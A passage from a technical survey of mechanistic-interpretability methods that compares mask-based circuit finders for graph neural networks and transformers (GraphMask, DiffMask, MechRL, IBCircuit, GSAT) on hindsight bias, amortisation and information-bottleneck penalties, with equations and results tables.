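where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to $u$. Take a metric equal to $u^2$, with messages of 2 and 3 that both drop to 0. Replacing the first alone lowers the metric from 25 to 9, a change of −16. Replacing the second alone changes it by −21, and replacing both by −25. The interaction is $-25 + 16 + 21 = 12$, and the formula gives the same: $(-2) \times 2 \times (-3) = 12$.

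EAP omits this term because it uses only first derivatives. EAP-IG accounts for some of the curvature but divides it among the individual edges, so its scores don't show which edges interact. Ying and colleagues raised the same concern about GNNs, where an edge may matter only if another path completes a cycle. Methods that train all masks together respond to interactions during training, but they also end with one number per edge.

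The proof requires a smooth metric and small changes, and it does not show that message passing helped because of interactions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this. With one of the GNN architectures they tried, removing the connections improved the selection score in some versions.

The test also differs greatly from the setting where researchers would want to use these methods. The largest held-out graph had 1,520 edges, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 Small's, and none of the models had the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each component. Tan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two IOI cases and did not run Edge Pruning. Training GCL requires known circuits, which nobody has for an ordinary language model. The PGExplainer adaptation can be trained without them, but Tan and colleagues chose its settings using known circuits from the training pairs. On an ordinary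 model, a researcher would have to choose the settings by faithfulness, and Subnetwork Probing scored very well on faithfulness while missing most of the circuit.

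## Masks fitted to a single example

A mask can preserve a prediction perfectly and still leave out most of what the model used to make it. This can happen when a method searches for the smallest subgraph that yields a known answer, because that subgraph may be enough on its own even though the model relied on more. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this error hindsight bias, and they built a task with a known correct explanation to measure it.

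### Counting coloured edges

Each input is a star graph, with a central node joined to between 6 and 12 outer nodes by edges of various colours. Given a query of two colours, say black and blue, a one-layer GNN predicts whether the black edges outnumber the blue ones. The trained GNN got every example right. It can only do this by counting both colours, so the correct explanation contains exactly the black and blue edges.

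Suppose a graph has four black edges and two blue ones. With a single black edge and nothing else, the count is one to zero and the answer is still "more black". A search that rewards small subgraphs will therefore keep only that edge. Its precision is perfect, because the GNN did use the edge, but its recall is one sixth. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{6}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{6}} = 0.286$$

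or 28.6 on a scale of 100. If black is not ahead, the search can delete every edge, since an empty graph has no black majority either.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran several methods on this task, including two versions of GraphMask. The per-example version fits separate gates to each graph, while the amortised version trains one function to set the gates for all graphs. Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges whose removal leaves the prediction unchanged.

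| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, per example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, amortised | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

GNNExplainer did no better than erasure search, even though Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose its cutoff to maximise F1 on validation data. Integrated gradients also explains one graph at a time, yet it scored 90.8. It gives every edge a share of the output instead of looking for a small sufficient set, so all four black edges receive a score. Explaining a single example therefore need not cause hindsight bias, which comes from shrinking a subgraph against a known answer. For the same reason, EAP-IG should be less prone to this bias in transformers than a learned mask.

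A necessity test would reject the single-edge explanation. Without that edge, three black edges still outnumber two blue ones, so the answer stays the same. But a subgraph with two of the four black edges passes both tests, even though it omits the other two and both blue edges. It gives the right answer alone, and removing it leaves two edges of each colour, so the GNN no longer predicts a black majority.

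### One gate function for every graph

In the amortised version of GraphMask, a small neural network $g$ with parameters $\pi$ computes the gate for each edge at each layer $k$:

$$z_{u,v}^{(k)} = g_\pi\big(h_u^{(k-1)},\, h_v^{(k-1)},\, m_{u,v}^{(k)}\big)$$

The network that predicts the mask takes as input the states of an edge's two endpoints and the message between them, all of which the GNN also has at that point. It has no access to the later layers or the final prediction. Schlichtkrull and colleagues train it on many graphs and then use it to explain graphs outside the training set.

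The star graph shows why this helps. In this GNN, every node's starting state depends only on the query, and a message depends only on that state and the edge's colour. The gate function's inputs are therefore identical for the four black edges, and it must keep or drop all four. It also can't drop the blue edges only when black edges outnumber them, because its inputs contain no information about the other edges. If it dropped blue edges everywhere, the GNN would fail on graphs with two black edges and four blue ones, so it has to keep both colours to work across the training set.

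Training adjusts the gate function together with the baseline messages that replace dropped ones, one vector $b^{(k)}$ per layer, while the GNN's own weights stay fixed:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi,\, b} \sum_{G} \Big[\, \#\{\text{open gates}\} + \lambda\,\big(D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)] - \beta\big) \Big]$$

Here $D$ measures how far the masked prediction $f(G_S)$ is from the original, and $\beta$ is a tolerance, set to 0.03. The multiplier $\lambda$ grows while $D$ exceeds $\beta$. The gates use the hard-concrete distribution and start open.

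Training across examples isn't sufficient by itself. The information-bottleneck method in the table also used a network trained on many graphs, with the same inputs as GraphMask's, but it mixed messages with random noise instead of replacing them with a learned baseline, and its F1 score was only 52.6. Still, amortisation raised GraphMask's own F1 score from 41.2 to 99.4.

The two versions also gave different results on a real model, the three-layer question-answering GNN. Amortised GraphMask kept 27% of the edges with almost no loss of accuracy, and about half of those edges were in the lowest layer. Of the edges kept by the per-example version, 0.4% were in the lowest layer and 91.0% in the top layer. GNNExplainer similarly assigned only 4.3% of its total attribution to the lowest layer. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues dropped whole layers, accuracy fell by 26% without the lowest layer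 and by about 7% without the top one, which supports the amortised version. Near the output, a few messages may be enough to determine the answer, so a search for the smallest subgraph would tend to select edges there, and a per-prompt search in a transformer could do the same.

Withholding later layers gives less protection in a deep network than in the star graph, because a node's state in the upper layers may already contain the answer, and a gate function that reads this state can use it.

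### From input words to circuits

The same group also developed this approach for transformers in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020). Their method, DiffMask, usually masks input tokens instead of edges. It applies a small classifier to the model's hidden states at each layer, up to a chosen one. A token is dropped if any classifier marks it for removal. The model then runs again with a learned baseline in place of the dropped tokens.

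In their toy task, a model gets a query of two digits and decides whether a sequence contains more of the first than the second, for example more 8s than 1s. Erasure search again kept a single 8. DiffMask kept every digit when it could use only the embeddings, which don't show what digits are in the query. When it could use the next layer, where the model had combined the digits with the query, it kept all the 8s and 1s. However, the model was a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, not a transformer.

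For transformers, the evidence of hindsight bias consists of examples. In one, BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words, was asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Erasure search kept essentially only the answer, "Stanford University", and discarded the question. BERT does give that answer when it sees nothing else, but it may still have used the question when it had the full text. DiffMask kept the question, the word "practice" and the names of other candidate places. Without amortisation, its result resembled that of erasure search. Nobody knows the correct mask for this example, so neither method's mask can be given an F1 score.

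A year later, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, learned one mask and one baseline for a whole dataset. They looked for hidden units in a recurrent language model whose replacement would switch its preferred verb between singular and plural. Replacing five of the 1,300 units at the subject of the sentence succeeded 88.8% of the time. A penalty discouraged changes to the model's other predictions. Edge Pruning also uses the same mask for every input, but applies it to the edges of a transformer.

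Edge Pruning resembles these methods in its hard-concrete gates, adjustable penalty and use of replacement values. It could share these features with GraphMask without being derived from it, because both draw on methods for making networks smaller. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) connects Edge Pruning's masks to one such method, CoFi.

### What a shared mask can still fit

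A transformer might solve the colour task with one head that counts black items and another that counts blue ones. A mask fitted to a single prompt can drop the blue head if black is ahead in that prompt. A mask shared by many prompts can drop it too if black is ahead in all of them, so sharing a mask helps only when the prompts vary. For the same reason, a circuit found on one template may not work on another. Edge Pruning's two circuits for true-or-false expressions, for example, each did worse on the other's type of prompt.

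Circuits for individual prompts lack even this protection. *Query Circuits* (2025) aims to explain how a model answers a particular prompt rather than how it performs a task in general. If the search for such a circuit minimises the number of edges needed to produce the known answer, it faces the same problem as GNNExplainer.

Averaging over prompts also creates a problem that a single-example mask doesn't have. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, a shared circuit can combine the different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing tasks. The tasks included addition and entity binding, in which a prompt lists several boxes with one object in each and the model has to name the object in a particular box. The study used EAP-IG to find circuits with 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

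| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts appears as faithful as the two specialised ones, so one cannot tell from its faithfulness that it covers two tasks. Of its edges, 28% appear in both specialised circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with the cruder EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit worked for addition but scored only 0.08 on entity binding.

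### Moving a circuit to another version of its task

Few researchers would mix addition with entity binding by accident, but prompts for a single task may also differ in how the model handles them. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names. They found a circuit for each variant and compared variants that differed in only one respect, which gave 136 pairs across three models. For a circuit $C_i$ found on variant $i$ and tested on the prompts $D_j$ of variant $j$, the shortfall is

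$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where $f$ is faithfulness. The comparison is with variant $j$'s own circuit, so an unusually hard set of prompts affects both terms.

Some shortfall could come from the choice of test prompts. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues drew two random samples, with replacement, from a variant's 200 test prompts and measured the same circuit on both. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences as the noise floor. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as a failure if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

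Of the 136 pairs, only 43 transferred in both directions, while 86 transferred in one direction and seven in neither. All nine pairs from a repeated-sequence completion task transferred both ways, so changing the surface form doesn't always prevent transfer.

The 86 one-way failures are weak evidence of different mechanisms, because a circuit can fail simply by being poor everywhere. In the IOI task on GPT-2 Small, for example, the circuit found on prompts that mention the repeated name second scores 0.52 on prompts that mention it first. The circuit found on those prompts scores 0.85, so this counts as a shortfall of 33 points. But the transferred circuit scores only 0.59 on its own prompts, so its score fell by only 7 points when it was moved.

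A failure in both directions is harder to explain by one circuit being poor everywhere. The table lists these seven pairs, with shortfalls in percentage points. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | First variant | Second variant | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
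| GPT-2 Small | IOI with names | IOI with letters | 27.0 | 12.7 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI with names | IOI with letters | 14.2 | 10.1 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI with names | IOI with letters | 7.8 | 26.9 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI with three people | IOI with an extra sentence | 6.4 | 24.2 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binding, 1st of 8 objects | Binding, 8th of 8 objects | 39.0 | 18.1 | 0.45 |
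| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding, 3rd of 8 objects | Binding, 8th of 8 objects | 53.8 | 12.1 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding, 4th of 8 objects | Binding, 8th of 8 objects | 30.1 | 5.9 | 0.48 |

Replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X" caused two-way failures in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result for the last pair is less certain because its smaller shortfall barely exceeded the noise floor.

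The floor also leaves out the variation that comes from finding the circuit again with other prompts. It measures what happens when the test prompts change. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant had an overlap of only 0.58. The median overlap was close to that for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) or one way (0.55), but it was 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts before looking for circuits. They compute each prompt's EAP-IG scores, cluster prompts with similar scores and find one circuit per cluster. On the seven pairs, the clustering largely separated the two variants, though they had told the algorithm how many clusters to make. The clusters' circuits showed a clear boundary between variants for four pairs and a weaker one for a fifth, while circuits from random groups showed a boundary for two. On the other pairs,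 clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

### Amortised circuit finders

GraphMask addressed this problem by training a function on many examples, and the closest equivalent for circuits is a procedure trained on many tasks. Tan and colleagues' amortised GNN is one such procedure. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trained another by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a policy learns from rewards. The policy starts from the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 Small with the strongest EAP-IG scores for a task. At each step it cuts up to 30 edges, cuts all the remaining outgoing edges of one component, or stops. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

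Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven new tasks. On a task about gendered pronouns, it found a circuit of 628 edges with a faithfulness of 0.997, on a scale based on KL divergence where 1 is a perfect match. On a simple syllogism, it found a circuit of 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of only 0.826. Further training on each new task improved most of the circuits.

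In Khadka's controls, removing a circuit from the model reduced faithfulness to about zero, as did replacing it with the same number of random edges. In nine of ten tasks, the policy's circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-scoring EAP-IG edges, so the policy had learned to do more than copy the initial ranking. A policy trained from scratch on each new task kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges as the pretrained one, despite training for more than twice as long.

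Another check was whether the circuits contained the components that earlier researchers had identified. They contained most or all of them, including all seven for gendered pronouns, but a random circuit of 628 edges would nearly always pass this check if keeping one edge is enough to include a head. Each head in GPT-2 Small has a little over 400 of the model's 32,491 edges, so a random set of that size would touch each head about eight times.

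None of these controls tests for hindsight bias. The two black edges in the star graph would also pass a necessity test, and random edges are a weak baseline for any method that uses the model's output, as MechRL does throughout its search. Its policy receives the circuit's current faithfulness after every cut, and Khadka keeps the most faithful of sixteen attempts, which takes about 2,500 model runs per task. GraphMask's gate function gets no such feedback on a new graph. MechRL is amortised in that experience from one task helps with the next, but it can still fit each new task's known answers.

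ACDC, which starts from scratch on each task, found smaller circuits than MechRL with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 for nine of the ten tasks. For gendered pronouns, ACDC needed 67 edges, while MechRL kept 390 even after further training. The star graph shows that a smaller circuit isn't necessarily more accurate, so this comparison can't determine which method's circuits are closer to what the model does.

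Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, amortise differently. They compute importance scores for the heads and MLP blocks of a small model and use a learned matrix $W$ to turn these into scores for a larger one, $\hat{s}_L = s_S W$. During training, the predicted scores set the mix of clean and corrupted activations for each component of the larger model. The loss combines the KL divergence from the clean output with a penalty on mask size. In the zero-shot test, they train $W$ on five tasks and apply it to a sixth without using the larger model's output on that task. This comes closer to GraphMask's restriction, though the small model's scores still depend on the small model's output.

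The next table gives their results for moving from a one-billion-parameter to a three-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The measure is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. An untrained matrix scores 0.25 on every task. Direct attribution computes the scores on the larger model itself, and the last column gives the results when the small model's scores are shuffled.

| Task | Direct attribution | Zero-shot transfer | Scrambled scores |
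|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Scrambling the scores hurts most on multiple choice and arithmetic, where the small model's circuit must be contributing something. On the easy science questions, scrambled scores still give about two thirds of the gain over an untrained matrix, so $W$ alone accounts for much of that gain. Shuffling the columns of $W$, or matching components only by their relative depth, gave scores of 0.30 or less on every task.

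Transfer beats direct attribution by a wide margin only on addition and subtraction, where direct attribution is barely better than an untrained matrix. Transfer looks worse where direct attribution is stronger. On multiple choice, transfer from the 0.5-billion- to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 0.30, against 1.07 for direct attribution. Shao and colleagues report this as a recovery of 27.8%, but an untrained matrix would recover 23% by the same calculation.

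None of these amortised methods has been tested on a transformer the way GraphMask was tested, and there appears to be no published version of that test for transformers. Such a test would need a transformer with known counting components, along with prompts in which either colour can win. Researchers could then fit one mask per prompt, one mask for all prompts and one amortised gate function, and score each against the known components. DiffMask's digit task comes closest, but it used a recurrent network and masked inputs and hidden states rather than edges.

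## Penalising the information an explanation keeps

Hindsight bias arises when a method penalises every edge it keeps, because one black edge incurs a smaller penalty than four. A method can instead penalise the information it keeps, regardless of the number of edges. Miao, Liu and Li (2022) give a chemical reason for doing so in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. The groups that make a molecule soluble in water are of similar sizes, but those that make it insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbon atoms, so no single size limit suits them all.

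Yu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition*, wrote the objective as

$$\max_{G_S} \; I(G_S; Y) - \beta\, I(G_S; G)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards a subgraph $G_S$ that predicts the label $Y$. The second penalises whatever $G_S$ reveals about the input graph $G$, and $\beta$ sets how much that costs. An objective of this kind is called an information bottleneck.

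Even solving the objective exactly would not remove hindsight bias. In the star graph, suppose a search keeps one black edge when black is ahead and nothing otherwise. The result determines the label and carries no other information about the input. The full set of black and blue edges also determines the label, but it carries extra information about how many edges there are, so it scores lower for any $\beta$ above 0. Miao and colleagues prove that the objective recovers the true label-relevant subgraph for $\beta$ between 0 and 1, but their proof assumes that the label, apart from random noise, also determines the subgraph. This assumption fails for the star graph and for mutagenic molecules, where either a nitro or an amino group can be the correct explanation.

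### Bounds on the two terms

Computing the first term requires the probability of each label given the subgraph alone. If the subgraph is a nitro group, this means averaging over the thousands of molecules it could have come from. The second term requires the overall probability of selecting that subgraph, which again involves every possible input.

The usual solution replaces each unknown distribution with one that is easy to compute. Li and Eisner (2019), in *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck*, derive both replacements clearly for a different problem, stripping a language model's word vectors down to what a grammatical parser needs. For subgraphs, the bounds are

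$$I(G_S;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid G_S)\big] + H(Y), \qquad I(G_S;G) \le \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(G_S \mid G)\,\|\,Q(G_S)\big)\big]$$

where $q$ is a trained predictor and $Q$ is a prior, a fixed guess at how often each subgraph occurs. The error in each bound is itself a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the direction of the error is known. A low loss therefore guarantees a good value of the true objective, which GNNExplainer's use of Jensen's inequality does not.

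Yu and colleagues used the first bound but saw no reasonable prior for subgraphs. They estimated the second term with a network $f$ that scores pairs of graphs and subgraphs:

$$I(G;G_S) = \sup_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\big[f(G,G_S)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{f(G,G_S)}\big]$$

An inner loop trains $f$ to distinguish matched pairs, in which the subgraph comes from the graph it is paired with, from mismatched pairs, in which it comes from another graph. An outer loop then adjusts the subgraph. The method tries to minimise the information the subgraph keeps, but an imperfect $f$ always underestimates it, so the subgraph may appear compressed only because $f$ failed to detect some of that information. The nested loops are also slow. In Miao and colleagues' tests, the method needed about 150 hours on a set of molecules that theirs handled in 15 minutes.

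### GSAT's penalty

Miao and colleagues' Graph Stochastic Attention (GSAT) is a self-explainable GNN, in which a module selects a subgraph and the GNN predicts from it, with both trained together. The GNN first encodes the input, and a small network uses the states of each edge's endpoints to compute the probability $p$ of keeping that edge. GSAT then samples edges with these probabilities, and the same GNN predicts from the edges that were kept.

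The prior keeps every edge with the same probability $r$. The second bound then becomes a sum over edges, in which each edge contributes

$$p \log\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the penalty for an edge at $p = 0.9$ is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 = 0.37$ nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The penalty is zero at $p = 0.5$ and 0.37 again at $p = 0.1$. If an edge has no effect on the prediction, training therefore moves its probability to $r$. Deleting that edge for certain would incur a penalty of 0.69, the same as keeping it for certain.

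Miao and colleagues started $r$ at 0.9 and lowered it during training to 0.5 for two datasets and 0.7 for the rest. At 0.7, the penalty is 1.20 for deleting an edge and only 0.36 for keeping it. They fixed $\beta$ at one over the number of edges, so the penalty is averaged over edges. In a molecule with 20 bonds and $r = 0.5$, raising the probability of keeping four of them from 0.5 to 0.9 adds $4 \times 0.37 / 20 = 0.07$ to the loss, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that.

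These scores are easy to misread as a sparse mask. Suppose four of the 20 bonds matter and have probabilities near 1, while the other 16 settle at 0.7. A cutoff of 0.5 would select all 20. A typical random draw keeps about 15, so the GNN does not make its predictions from the four bonds alone. Miao and colleagues rank the edges and take the top ones, so someone still has to choose how many to take. For their pictures, they rescale each graph's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. This hides the irrelevant bonds, but it would also hide half the bonds in a graph whose scores all lay between 0.69 and 0.71.

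The penalty is also too loose an upper bound to measure how much information an explanation keeps. The prior covers every pair of nodes, joined or not, and each unjoined pair adds a constant 1.20 nats when $r$ is 0.7. A molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds has 170 unjoined pairs, which add about 205 nats. Over a training set of 4,000 molecules, the true mutual information cannot exceed $\log 4000$, or 8.3 nats. The constant doesn't affect training.

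### IBCircuit

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu et al., 2025) applies the objective to transformers. Tingyang Xu and Yu Rong worked on both this paper and the 2020 graph method, so in this case the idea passed directly from GNN research to circuit analysis.

IBCircuit mixes each attention head's output $h_i$ with Gaussian noise:

$$\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

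The mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ come from the head's own outputs over a batch of task prompts. For example, suppose a head outputs 5 on one prompt, and its outputs over the batch have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. At $\lambda = 0.8$, later components receive a random value with a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\lambda = 0$, they receive a random value around 3, which carries no information about the prompt. In the edge version, each connection has its own $\lambda$, and a component receives the sum of its separately mixed inputs, as in Edge Pruning.

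Training adjusts only the $\lambda$ values, one per head or edge, which all prompts share. The first part of the loss is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the noisy model's. The second comes from comparing the noisy activation with pure noise. If $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which $h_i$ differs from its average, the penalty for one component is

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{2}\,\big(1 + z_i^2\big) - \lambda_i - \log(1-\lambda_i)$$

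The average of $z_i^2$ over the batch is 1, so the expression simplifies to $-\log(1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda)$. The table compares this with GSAT's penalty, treating an activation as a single number.

| Value of $p$ or $\lambda$ | GSAT, $r = 0.5$ | GSAT, $r = 0.7$ | IBCircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.99 |
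| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 | Infinite |

In IBCircuit, $\lambda$ therefore settles at 0 for an irrelevant head, which avoids the problem with reading GSAT's scores. But $\lambda$ can never reach 1, so even an essential head runs with a little noise during the search.

The bound is fairly tight for a single component, overestimating the information by at most 0.1 nats if the activations are Gaussian. The total over all components can be much looser, because it ignores overlap between them. Two heads with identical outputs and $\lambda = 0.9$ would together add 4.43 nats to the total, though they jointly carry only 2.55.

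The formula Bian and colleagues print for the total has a separate problem. It replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum, and that sum is negative, so the logarithm is undefined. In their results, a larger penalty weight gave lower average $\lambda$ values, which fits the formula for single components, so their code probably uses something close to that formula.

To read off a circuit, the researcher chooses a number $k$ and keeps the $k$ heads or edges with the highest $\lambda$.

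Bian and colleagues tested IBCircuit on GPT-2 Small with IOI and a task called Greater-Than. A Greater-Than prompt might be "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The score is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. They compared IBCircuit with Subnetwork Probing, ACDC and attribution patching (the component version of EAP) for heads, and with ACDC and EAP for edges.

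On IOI, IBCircuit was better than all three methods at recovering the heads that earlier researchers identified. It also reached a higher logit difference with few heads, though it fell behind with more than 90. On Greater-Than, ACDC recovered the known heads better, and its small circuits were more faithful. The two methods became comparable only above about 70 heads. In the edge comparisons, IBCircuit beat both baselines on both tasks. Its sparsest Greater-Than circuits kept a score above 50% and a KL divergence below 0.15.

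Bian and colleagues also ran IOI on GPT-2 XL, which has 2,235,025 edges in their graph. IBCircuit's circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges had a higher logit difference than EAP's, but the paper reports no advantage over EAP-IG. It does not compare IBCircuit with Edge Pruning, the most similar method, so it is unclear how much the information penalty adds to learned edge masks.

### Searching without corrupted prompts

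Bian and colleagues give two main reasons for using IBCircuit. It optimises all the masks together, whereas ACDC tests one edge at a time, and it does not require corrupted prompts for each new task. The first is a real advantage over ACDC, but Subnetwork Probing and Edge Pruning also train their masks together.

The second saves work but gives up control over what the search selects for. An average over IOI prompts preserves the signal that a name has been repeated, which is why Wang and colleagues did not use one. IBCircuit centres its noise on such an average. Suppose a head outputs about 5 on every IOI prompt because every prompt repeats a name. The noise that replaces this output is then also about 5, so the replacement changes almost nothing and the search drops the head, even though the model might fail without it. Choosing the noise therefore amounts to choosing an ablation, and circuit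 scores are known to be sensitive to that choice. Bian and colleagues did not try noise with other means or variances.

They did use corrupted prompts for evaluation, replacing the heads outside each circuit with activations from those prompts. Anyone repeating this test would still have to write the prompts. But the search and the test remove heads in different ways, so a circuit selected because of some quirk of the noise would have no special advantage in the test.

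### What the information penalty contributes

The penalty is only one of several features of GSAT and IBCircuit that could explain good results. Miao and colleagues separated the effects of GSAT's features on Spurious-Motif, a synthetic dataset in which one of three planted patterns determines a graph's class. In the training data, the rest of the graph also correlates with the class. At the weakest correlation, GSAT's edge scores had an AUROC of 79.8 on a scale of 100. This fell to 66.0 without the penalty and to 59.6 without random sampling. With a more expressive GNN, removing the penalty lowered the AUROC by only 1.3 points at the weakest correlation, but by about 8 points at the two stronger ones.

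GSAT's penalty also did better than a penalty on the sum of the edge weights. Results often became worse or less stable as $r$ approached 0, where GSAT's penalty favours sparse graphs. Miao and colleagues found that values of $r$ from 0.5 to 0.9 generally worked best.

Removing IBCircuit's information term made its recovery of known heads on IOI only slightly worse. Without the term, a $\lambda$ of 1 everywhere would be a perfect solution, so the ranking presumably reflected which values had risen furthest when training stopped. On Greater-Than, replacing the term with Subnetwork Probing's L0 penalty gave clearly worse circuits at all but the smallest sizes. These results support the information term as a practical way to rank heads, but they don't establish that the selected heads carry the minimum necessary information.

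The star-graph experiment is the closest test of noise against a known answer, and the information-bottleneck method's F1 score there was only 52.6, which is discouraging. The result may not carry over to IBCircuit, because it is for a GNN and the method's gate function had to work for many graphs, whereas IBCircuit fits its values to one task.

GSAT also has the advantage of training its predictor on randomly thinned graphs, which tightens the first bound. This advantage does not transfer to IBCircuit, which leaves the transformer's weights fixed, so the model has to process noisy activations unlike those it was trained on. Retraining the transformer would help, but the circuit would then belong to a different model.

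### Averaging edges before making a prediction

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, identified a flaw in GSAT and similar methods. If each edge has a probability of being kept, the prediction should be the average over the possible subgraphs:

$$F(p; G) = \sum_{S \subseteq G} f(S) \prod_{e \in S} p_e \prod_{e \notin S} (1 - p_e)$$

In practice, these self-explainable GNNs use the probabilities as edge weights and make one prediction from the average graph. GNNExplainer uses the same shortcut, but only when searching for a mask, whereas in these GNNs it also affects how the model learns.

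Chen and colleagues prove that the two predictions differ even for a linear GNN if it has more than one layer. Suppose a message crosses a bond in the first layer and returns across it in the second. If the bond is present half the time, the message gets through both layers half the time, so its average strength is 0.5. If the bond is instead always present with a weight of 0.5, each layer halves the message, so its strength is 0.25.

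To measure the consequences, they randomly perturbed GSAT's edge scores and recorded how much the prediction changed. The change was two to three times smaller than when they averaged predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. They take low sensitivity as a sign that the prediction depends too little on the explanation. But their definition covers only perturbations that should change the label, and the test uses random ones without checking whether they should. A model can therefore also score well by being sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

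The proposed remedy, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights at only one layer, so that no weight multiplies itself. GMT-sam averages predictions over sampled subgraphs, then freezes the edge-selection module and trains a new predictor. The table gives the AUROC of the edge scores on Spurious-Motif, where a higher setting means a stronger misleading correlation.

| Method | Setting 0.5 | Setting 0.7 | Setting 0.9 |
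|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT, as Chen and colleagues report it | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| GSAT, as Miao and colleagues report it | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| GSAT started from a trained GNN, Miao and colleagues | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| GMT-lin | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| GMT-sam | 85.5 | 84.7 | 73.5 |

GMT-sam scores higher than ordinary GSAT at every setting, but at the highest setting it is only slightly ahead of the GSAT score that Miao and colleagues report. Starting GSAT from an already trained GNN works about as well as GMT-sam at the first two settings and much better at the third. These results come from separate studies, so small differences mean little. Still, the flaw in the averaging may not be the main reason for GSAT's lower scores.

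In a transformer, each edge of the computation graph carries its message only once per run, so a mask weight would not be multiplied by itself in a purely linear network. But attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear, so their average output generally differs from their output on the average input. The flaw can therefore occur in any circuit method that treats mask values as probabilities but runs the model on their average.

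IBCircuit does not do this, because $\lambda$ is an amount of signal and not a probability. A related problem is that its search optimises a model in which every head is partly noisy, while the final circuit keeps or removes each head entirely. One of Bian and colleagues' results suggests that this matters for small circuits. On Greater-Than, a version with hard-concrete gates, which can close fully during training, scored better than IBCircuit below about 45 heads, although every method's circuits were far from the full model's output at those sizes. IBCircuit scored better on larger circuits.

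### Later criticisms and how far they apply

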